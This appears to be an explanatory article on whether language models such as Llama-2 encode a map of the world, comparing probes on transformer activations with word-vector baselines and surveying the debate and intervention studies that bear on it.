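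Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for all test places in the same country, which removes any ordering within countries. This improved every method, raising Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Within a country, the scatter in the probe's predictions reduces accuracy more than their weak ordering improves it.

### Removing the word vectors, and then the countries

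To find out whether transformers and word vectors hold the same geographic information, Barenholtz fitted a regression that predicts a place's transformer activations from its word vector, then split the activations into the predictable part and the remainder.

The part of the activations that word vectors can predict accounts for a third of the variance or less. But when he removed it and retrained the probe, Llama-2's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on which word vectors he used. Pythia's fell from 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.20 and 0.29. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference, and neither did using word vectors that belonged to the wrong places. Most of the information the probe uses in a transformer is therefore also in word vectors.

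The shared information could be just the place's country, since both kinds of vector reflect it. So he also removed everything in the activations that a regression could predict from country alone. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance, and the probe's R² dropped to 0.01 or less for both transformers.

The design of the test nearly guarantees that drop. Because 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, removing what a regression on country predicts would remove most of even a true latitude signal, leaving at most about 4% of the variance to explain. The test would have given nearly the same result whether Llama-2 had a detailed map or only a list of countries.

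The correlations within countries are more informative. After the removal, a new probe ordered places within countries much *better* than the original one had:

| Llama-2-7B activations | r within countries, latitude | r within countries, longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Without country information | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Also without the rest of the word-vector information | 0.46 | 0.39 |
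| Also without random directions instead | 0.54 | 0.52 |

A probe trained on coordinates from around the world can reduce its error most by getting the country right, so training favors weights that do this, even if they scatter places within each country. Once the country information is removed, the probe can reduce its error only by ordering places within countries. Llama-2's activations therefore contain considerably more local geography than the correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 suggest. Pythia's correlations also rose, from 0.20 and 0.12 to 0.47 and 0.49. Barenholtz says every method orders places poorly within countries, which is true of the standard probe but understates how much local geography the transformers' activations contain.

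Some of this local information also exists in word vectors. When Barenholtz removed what the word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations for Llama-2 fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions hardly changed them. Most of the ordering survived, and a linear regression on averaged word vectors can't supply that part. Adding the word vectors to the complete activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the word vectors contain almost nothing about worldwide coordinates that the activations lack.

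A probe on GloVe also relies on country information. When Barenholtz deleted the directions for different kinds of words, deleting those for country names reduced the probe's accuracy the most. But R² fell by only 0.095 for latitude and 0.091 for longitude, leaving about four-fifths of the original accuracy.

### Words that follow the coordinates

A probe could be using words like those Barenholtz found to track latitude and longitude, such as British spellings for eastern places. He first excluded names of countries and nationalities, other geographic terms and any word that appears in at least three of the place names. His list of nationalities was evidently incomplete, since *mozambican* and *australians* are among the words closest to southern places.

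British spelling is a coarse signal of longitude. Most places that English-language writers describe in British spelling, such as Britain, India and Australia, are east of the Americas. A probe could use spelling to separate Sydney from Chicago by more than 200 degrees of longitude, but not to separate Sydney from Perth, 35 degrees away, because people write about both in the same way. The word *dengue* is a similarly coarse signal of latitude in the south. It separates tropical places from temperate ones, but most of Brazil's large cities are associated with it. A probe that combines many such words could sort places by region, although no single word gives a coordinate.

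### Training without a continent

Gurnee and Tegmark had left out only one country at a time. Barenholtz left out a whole continent, training each probe on four of the five main continents and predicting the places on the remaining one. These are the median errors in degrees, with latitude first:

| Continent left out | GloVe | word2vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 / 33 | 24 / 28 | 18 / 26 | 20 / 17 |
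| Americas | 19 / 142 | 16 / 145 | 19 / 142 | 27 / 153 |
| Asia | 12 / 77 | 10 / 90 | 9 / 63 | 7 / 70 |
| Europe | 38 / 39 | 38 / 32 | 40 / 26 | 34 / 24 |
| Oceania | 61 / 168 | 60 / 176 | 45 / 181 | 54 / 148 |
| *R² over all five* | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.22 / −0.64 |
| *Median error, random split* | 12 / 34 | 11 / 30 | 5 / 13 | 3 / 8 |

Entity vectors had an R² of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. Every method therefore did worse than always predicting the average coordinates of all the places.

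But a probe trained on only the other four continents has no access to that average. An uninformed guess would instead be the average of those four continents. With approximate midpoints for each continent's places, such as 90° E for Asia and 85° W for the Americas, this guess would score an R² of about −0.7 for longitude and −0.4 for latitude. Llama-2's longitudes are about as good as this guess, while its latitudes and those of the entity vectors seem somewhat better.

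The longitude half of the test is also unfair to a model that really does contain a globe. Suppose that the activations held each place's position as a point on a sphere, in the three coordinates that Konkol and colleagues used. Along the equator, a linear probe would then be a formula of the form

longitude = a + b × sin(longitude) + c × cos(longitude)

If a = 77, b = 13 and c = −77, this is right to within a degree at 0°, 90° E and 150° E. At 90° W it gives 64° E, an error of about 154 degrees, and Llama-2's median error for the Americas was 153. A perfect globe would thus fail this test about as badly as Llama-2 did, because longitude is an angle and a linear probe treats it as a position on a line. (Pythia's error of 181 degrees for Oceania is more than any two places on a globe can differ.)

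Latitude does not have this problem, since it is nearly proportional to one of the three coordinates over most of the inhabited world, so the failures on latitude are evidence against a globe. A probe on Llama-2 trained without any European places missed their latitudes by 34 degrees, about the difference between Paris and Niamey in Niger. If the activations had a single north–south direction that worked everywhere, the probe should have found it from the other four continents. Such a direction may still exist, and the probe may have relied on regional signals instead because they predicted the training places better. Training a probe to predict points on a sphere, or restricting it to fewer directions, might help settle this.

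### Wikipedia on both sides, and an older model

Barenholtz calls the entity vectors an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's accuracy once someone has identified the place. He says they are not a fair competitor to a transformer. Llama-2 has to work out from the name alone which place the name refers to, while each entity vector belongs to a place that a person or program has already looked up.

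The places also come from Wikipedia, as does the text used to train the entity vectors. Each place has a fairly popular English article, so the vectors have good source material for most of the list. Standard Wikipedia2Vec also learns from links between articles, and Hecht and Moxley found that such links become much rarer as the distance between places grows. Entity vectors may therefore contain a stronger geographic signal than ordinary text would provide.

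Every method does worse on places without an entity vector, which are probably more obscure on average. On the 695 such test places that GloVe covers, R² falls to 0.70 and 0.71 for Llama-2 and to 0.34 and 0.28 for GloVe. Llama-2's lead over GloVe is about the same for latitude and larger for longitude than on places with an entity vector, so leaving these places out of the comparison doesn't exaggerate the transformer's advantage.

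The largest transformer in the study is Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Llama-2-70B scored only 0.03 higher in Gurnee and Tegmark's test, but its R² of 0.91 is already close to the country-mean predictor's, so even a large improvement within countries would barely change the score. The correlations within countries would show such an improvement. Barenholtz says researchers should run his baseline against larger models.

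There is some evidence that newer models contain more information about local geography. Decoupes and Guille also asked models for the coordinates of their French municipalities. The best model, a Mistral with 24 billion parameters, was wrong by 87 km on average, in a country about 1,000 km from north to south. This measures the model's answers, not its activations, so it isn't comparable with the probe results. In their regressions on activations, accuracy tended to rise with model size from 500 million to 32 billion parameters. Those regressions were also more accurate when the input was a question instead of the name alone, so a probe on bare names may underestimate what a model can recover.

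Cities are still much harder to identify than countries, however. In *GPSBench* (2026), 14 newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched coordinates to the right country 59% to 97% of the time, but to the right city at most 23% of the time.

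## Does success with word vectors weaken the claim that language models learn a map?

Word vectors locate places less accurately than transformers do, but well enough to raise doubts about what a probe can prove. The doubts rest on a short argument:

1. Word vectors have no world model.
2. Researchers can decode the coordinates of places from word vectors.
3. Therefore, decoding coordinates from a system does not on its own show that the system has a world model.

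The argument is valid. If both premises are true, word vectors have decodable coordinates but no world model, and this one case refutes the rule that decodable coordinates always mean a world model.

The success of word vectors does not show that language models have no map. Someone who has memorised a list of capitals can name the capital of Peru, and so can a geographer. The first person's success shows that the question is a poor test of geographical understanding, but it is not evidence that the geographer lacks it. Barenholtz likewise does not claim that language models necessarily lack internal models of the world. He accepts that their advantage over word vectors could come from a better encoding of word associations or from something different in kind.

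The argument also leaves room for degrees. A finding supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds of a map after the finding = odds before × P(finding, if there is a map) / P(finding, if there is none)

If a probe would recover rough coordinates with or without a map, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the finding doesn't change the odds of a map. If a very accurate result has a probability of 0.9 with a map and 0.3 without one, it turns even odds into three to one in favour of a map. Llama-2's accuracy might be such a result, since averaged word vectors do much worse. But fixed vectors for identified places close much of the gap, and a predictor given only the country does better than Llama-2. High accuracy without a map is therefore more likely than it first seemed, so the ratio is closer to 1.

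### Marcus's reply to Gurnee and Tegmark

In October 2023, soon after Gurnee and Tegmark released their paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted their results but rejected their conclusion. He wrote that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, or that Chicago and Milwaukee appear together in sentences about the Great Lakes. He cited results from 2017 and the 2009 work with LSA. He also noted that the map drawn from Llama-2's activations had dozens of cities in the middle of the Atlantic, a mistake no competent person would make.

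Parts of this criticism have held up less well than others. Marcus doubted that large models do any better than the older techniques, but Barenholtz's comparison on the same places shows that they do much better. The probe, rather than the model, may also be the reason some cities were placed in the Atlantic. Ridge regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the training places, which in this dataset is probably near the longitude of central Europe. If the probe picked up only a weak signal of an American town's location, it would therefore place the town too far east, in the ocean, even if the model's activations contained the true position in some form that the probe missed.

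Ernie Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, proposed asking the language model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and a city that the probe puts in the right place. If the model gives the distance from the mistaken position, it is using the map that the probe found. Davis would bet "very long odds" that it does not, but Marcus reports no results from the test.

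If the model answered correctly about a city that the probe misplaced, that would be weak evidence either way, because the error could be in the probe alone. But if the model's wrong answers matched the probe's errors across hundreds of cities, the match would be hard to explain unless the model used the positions the probe recovers.

### Could word vectors have a map too?

Many people find the first premise obvious because word vectors are so simple, but being simple and fixed can't disqualify them as maps. Barenholtz emphasises that no network processes the place name and that averaging is the only computation. A printed atlas performs no computation at all, and it is certainly a map.

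Someone can therefore accept all the experiments and still argue that if decodable coordinates amount to a crude map, then word vectors have a crude map too, since their coordinates can be decoded. The experiments alone cannot show whether to reject the claim that word vectors have no world model or the claim that decoding reveals one.

Several of the researchers who worked on word vectors lean towards the second reading. Louwerse and Zwaan concluded that language itself encodes geographical information, and Gatti and colleagues argue that a map does not strictly need a specialised spatial system. Karkada and colleagues trace the geometry of both word vectors and language models to co-occurrence statistics, but don't dismiss it for that reason. They see "a form of perceptual grounding" in the fact that models trained only on text arrange colours in a wheel.

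On this view, Gurnee and Tegmark posed a false choice when they asked whether models learn superficial statistics or representations that reflect the real world. People mention Lyon and Grenoble together partly because the cities are close, so the statistics also reflect the world.

Under this defence, however, the claim that language models learn a map would be true but much less surprising. If word vectors from 2013 already had a map, then finding one in Llama-2 shows little about what large models or their many layers add.

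### What counts as a map

Marcus agreed with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that the dispute depends on what people mean by a "model". "Map" is no clearer. Wes Gurnee announced the Llama-2 result on X as "a literal map of the world", in a thread that the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces. This could mean at least three things, and the evidence differs for each:

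| Meaning of "map" | Word vectors | Transformers trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates that a probe can decode | Yes, roughly | Yes, more accurately |
| Relations among places that fit together | Partly, mostly between countries and regions | Partly, including some order within countries |
| Something the system uses when it answers | A stored list of numbers answers no questions | Some evidence for regions, little for coordinates |

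If "map" means only decodable coordinates, the second premise contradicts the first, and the argument fails. If a map must be something the system uses, the first premise is plausible and the conclusion follows. But then the claim that language models learn a map is also a claim about use, which a probe does not test.

In a learned map, relations among places should be consistent. If Oslo is north of Berlin and Berlin is north of Rome, then Oslo should be north of Rome. A probe's predictions always pass this test because the probe gives each place a single latitude. Testing whether the relations are consistent inside the model requires a method that does not fit coordinates.

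Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, used such a method on two small transformers, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion parameters. For each country, they compared the real distances to other countries with the distances between the countries' activations. They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

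A pair is in the same order if, for example, Spain is closer to France than Poland is, both on the globe and in the activations. The average τ was about 0.2, so roughly 60% of pairs were in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues say these findings are not very robust or conclusive. Distances between activations, like cosines between word vectors, reflect much besides location.

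### Why decoding does not show use

A probe can combine activations in ways the model's later layers never do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from Nicholas Shea to show that a structural match isn't enough for representation. Suppose the neurons in a brain differ slightly in colour. Someone could pair neurons with things in the world so that the order of the colours matches some order among the things. But nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron, so the colours don't represent anything.

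Williams sets two conditions for counting a match between internal states and the world as a representation. The system's later processing has to respond to the internal structure, and the system's success at some task has to depend on how well that structure matches the world. Cells in a rat's hippocampus may meet both conditions. The connections between these cells correspond to which places are next to each other, and several models of route planning use those connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

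For a language model, this means that changing a city's encoded position should change the model's answers, and that the answers should be better when the encoded positions are closer to the truth. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a similar progression of evidence. A successful probe shows that the information is present. If removing the information lowers performance, the model was using it. If correcting the information improves performance, the model was misrepresenting something, which requires representing it in the first place.

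Williams also raises a difficulty specific to models trained on text. A model's internal states might match the statistics of place names, which in turn match the globe. The match with the statistics would then explain the model's success, and the match with the globe could be a side effect.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but most people keep writing *Warsaw*. A model that still answered *Warsaw* would be wrong about Poland but right about the most likely next word. Training that only rewards predicting the next word therefore suggests that the model represents text rather than the world. Further training on human ratings of answers might suggest that it represents the world, because the raters judge what the answers mean. Williams concludes that such models could plausibly represent the world, but that this has not been established.

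This has the odd consequence that two models could have identical activations for every city while only one represents the Earth, because their training rewarded different things. No probe could detect the difference, since a probe uses only the activations.

### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Two months after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared, Chen and colleagues tried to test directly whether a model uses the geographic information in its activations. They fitted probes that predict a city's coordinates from activations, then changed the activations in small steps that moved the probe's prediction either closer to the city's true location or further from it. The rest of the model then processed the altered activations.

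In their first experiment, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo. Moving the activations in earlier layers towards the true coordinates raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and adding random noise changed nothing. They also moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

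In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues had GPT-Neo continue sentences of the form "X is located in the country of" and changed the activations at the end of the city's name in the 12th layer. After 80 steps towards the true location, accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points. After 80 steps away from it, accuracy fell almost to zero.

They explain the difference by suggesting that the model was already close to the best it could do. But the procedure itself treats the two directions unequally. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the target removes a fixed share of the remaining error, while each step away adds the same share. If the share is 5%, the error after 80 steps is

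- towards the target: 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.02 times the original
- away from it: 1.05⁸⁰ ≈ 50 times the original

The activations would move about 49 times as far in the second case. A change that large could ruin the model's output for reasons unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues could have tested this with random changes of the same size, but they report a comparison with noise only for the classifier. The tiny improvement is therefore more trustworthy. It is statistically significant, but it suggests that the model barely uses what the probe corrected.

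The task also cannot distinguish knowledge of coordinates from knowledge of countries, because a probe trained on worldwide coordinates relies heavily on signals for country and region. Changing those signals would make GPT-Neo more or less likely to name Argentina even if it had no map. Asking which of two Japanese cities is further north would have been a better test.

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, intervened on a different part of geography, the distance between places. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into another to see which ones affect the output. They gave Gemma 2 2B two kinds of prompt about 249 British places. One said that the place was "near" a city, and the other gave a distance, such as 200 miles. Copying activations from the "near" prompt into the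 distance prompt had the strongest effect in the early layers, at the last token of the number. The effect was generally larger for longer distances.

These results are preliminary, and the two phrases have different numbers of tokens, so the copied activations do not line up exactly. The experiment shows where Gemma processes a stated distance, but not whether Gemma has learned how far apart two cities are, because De Sabbata and colleagues never changed a place's encoded position.

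### A transformer that learned Manhattan

Much stronger evidence of use comes from a model not trained on text. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a sequence of turns. The best model made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real one.

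Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model. They found a direction in its activations for each of 4,516 intersections, and could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then tested whether the model uses these positions:

- *Moving the taxi.* They changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though one success is a lenient standard.
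- *Turning the compass.* The activations also encode the direction from the taxi to its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues set this direction themselves, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18 degrees.
- *Removing the compass.* The model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues also explain why a model with an accurate map navigates so badly. The directions that represent different intersections overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, as it does on long and unusual routes, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger than the correct one and produce an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns less likely.

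The Manhattan model had an accurate map but sometimes tracked its position on it incorrectly. This undermines a common inference by sceptics. Marcus took illegal chess moves as a sign that language models have no real model of the board, and Vafa and colleagues took illegal turns as a sign of an incoherent map.

The result does not carry over directly to Llama-2. Every taxi route follows the street grid, and predicting the next turn always depends on the taxi's position. The next word in a newspaper story rarely depends on a city's longitude, so learning or using coordinates would help a language model much less. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested language models on spatial reasoning tasks, not on real places. It found spatial information in the middle layers that faded before the output, and describes this information as "weakly integrated into decision-making".

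### Barenholtz's reporting standard

Barenholtz proposes that researchers who decode a property from a language model should also try to decode it from static word vectors for the same items. They should then report how large the model's advantage is and what kind it is. A model might sort places into countries more reliably, which richer word associations could also explain, or it might show a different kind of structure, such as accurate positions within countries. The comparison takes little work and needs no access to the model.

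He has applied it to claims unrelated to geography. One study reported that 25 language models have an internal direction for pain, which separates sentences about pain from matched controls. Averaged word vectors ranked a pain sentence above a control 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the language models. The original study also reported that adding the pain direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour, and word vectors cannot serve as a comparison for that.

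How a language model compares with word vectors depends on which vectors a researcher chooses. A model can easily beat averaged word vectors but only match entity vectors, which belong to places that someone has already identified. Reporting both comparisons is therefore more informative than reporting either alone.

### Tests that could separate the readings

Barenholtz suggests using places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbouring words would imply. Reno, for example, is west of Los Angeles, but a representation based on states would put it to the east, because Nevada is east of California. Cayenne, in French Guiana, is a South American city with French institutions and the euro. A probe that averaged the signals for France and South America could put it in the Atlantic, about halfway between Paris and its true location.

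Descriptions of an invented place can distinguish more clearly between a learned map and word associations. Consider two sentences about an invented town called Arden, "Arden is 300 km west of Nairobi" and "Nairobi is 300 km west of Arden". They contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical and give the same location for Arden. A model that combined the description with a map would put Arden near Lake Victoria after the first sentence and in eastern Kenya after the second.

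Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, but the language models had still read about those continents. So his test shows whether one rule for reading coordinates works everywhere, not whether a model can work out facts about an area it has never encountered.

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could describe areas left out of their further training. They trained three models further on descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, leaving out some areas of each city, then asked the models to describe locations from their coordinates. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions they had seen. Models that received them as a continuous code, in which the numbers change gradually with position, were better at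 describing the missing areas.

This separates memory from generalisation, but the continuous code supplies much of the spatial structure that a text-trained model would have to learn. Before the extra training, two of the three models did worse than a baseline that picked a random description from the training data. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had limited knowledge of the two cities. But the baseline had an advantage, because its descriptions were already written in the style of the listings.

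An intervention on a text-trained model would be most informative if it moved a place within its country. Researchers could shift the encoded position of Lyon north towards Lille, leave the signals for France unchanged, and ask the model location questions about Lyon, such as its distance to Marseille, the direction to Paris and the nearest foreign border. If the model uses a map, the answers should all change to fit the new position. If it has learned separate facts about Lyon, they should stay the same or change inconsistently. Random changes of equal size to the activations would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing them at all.
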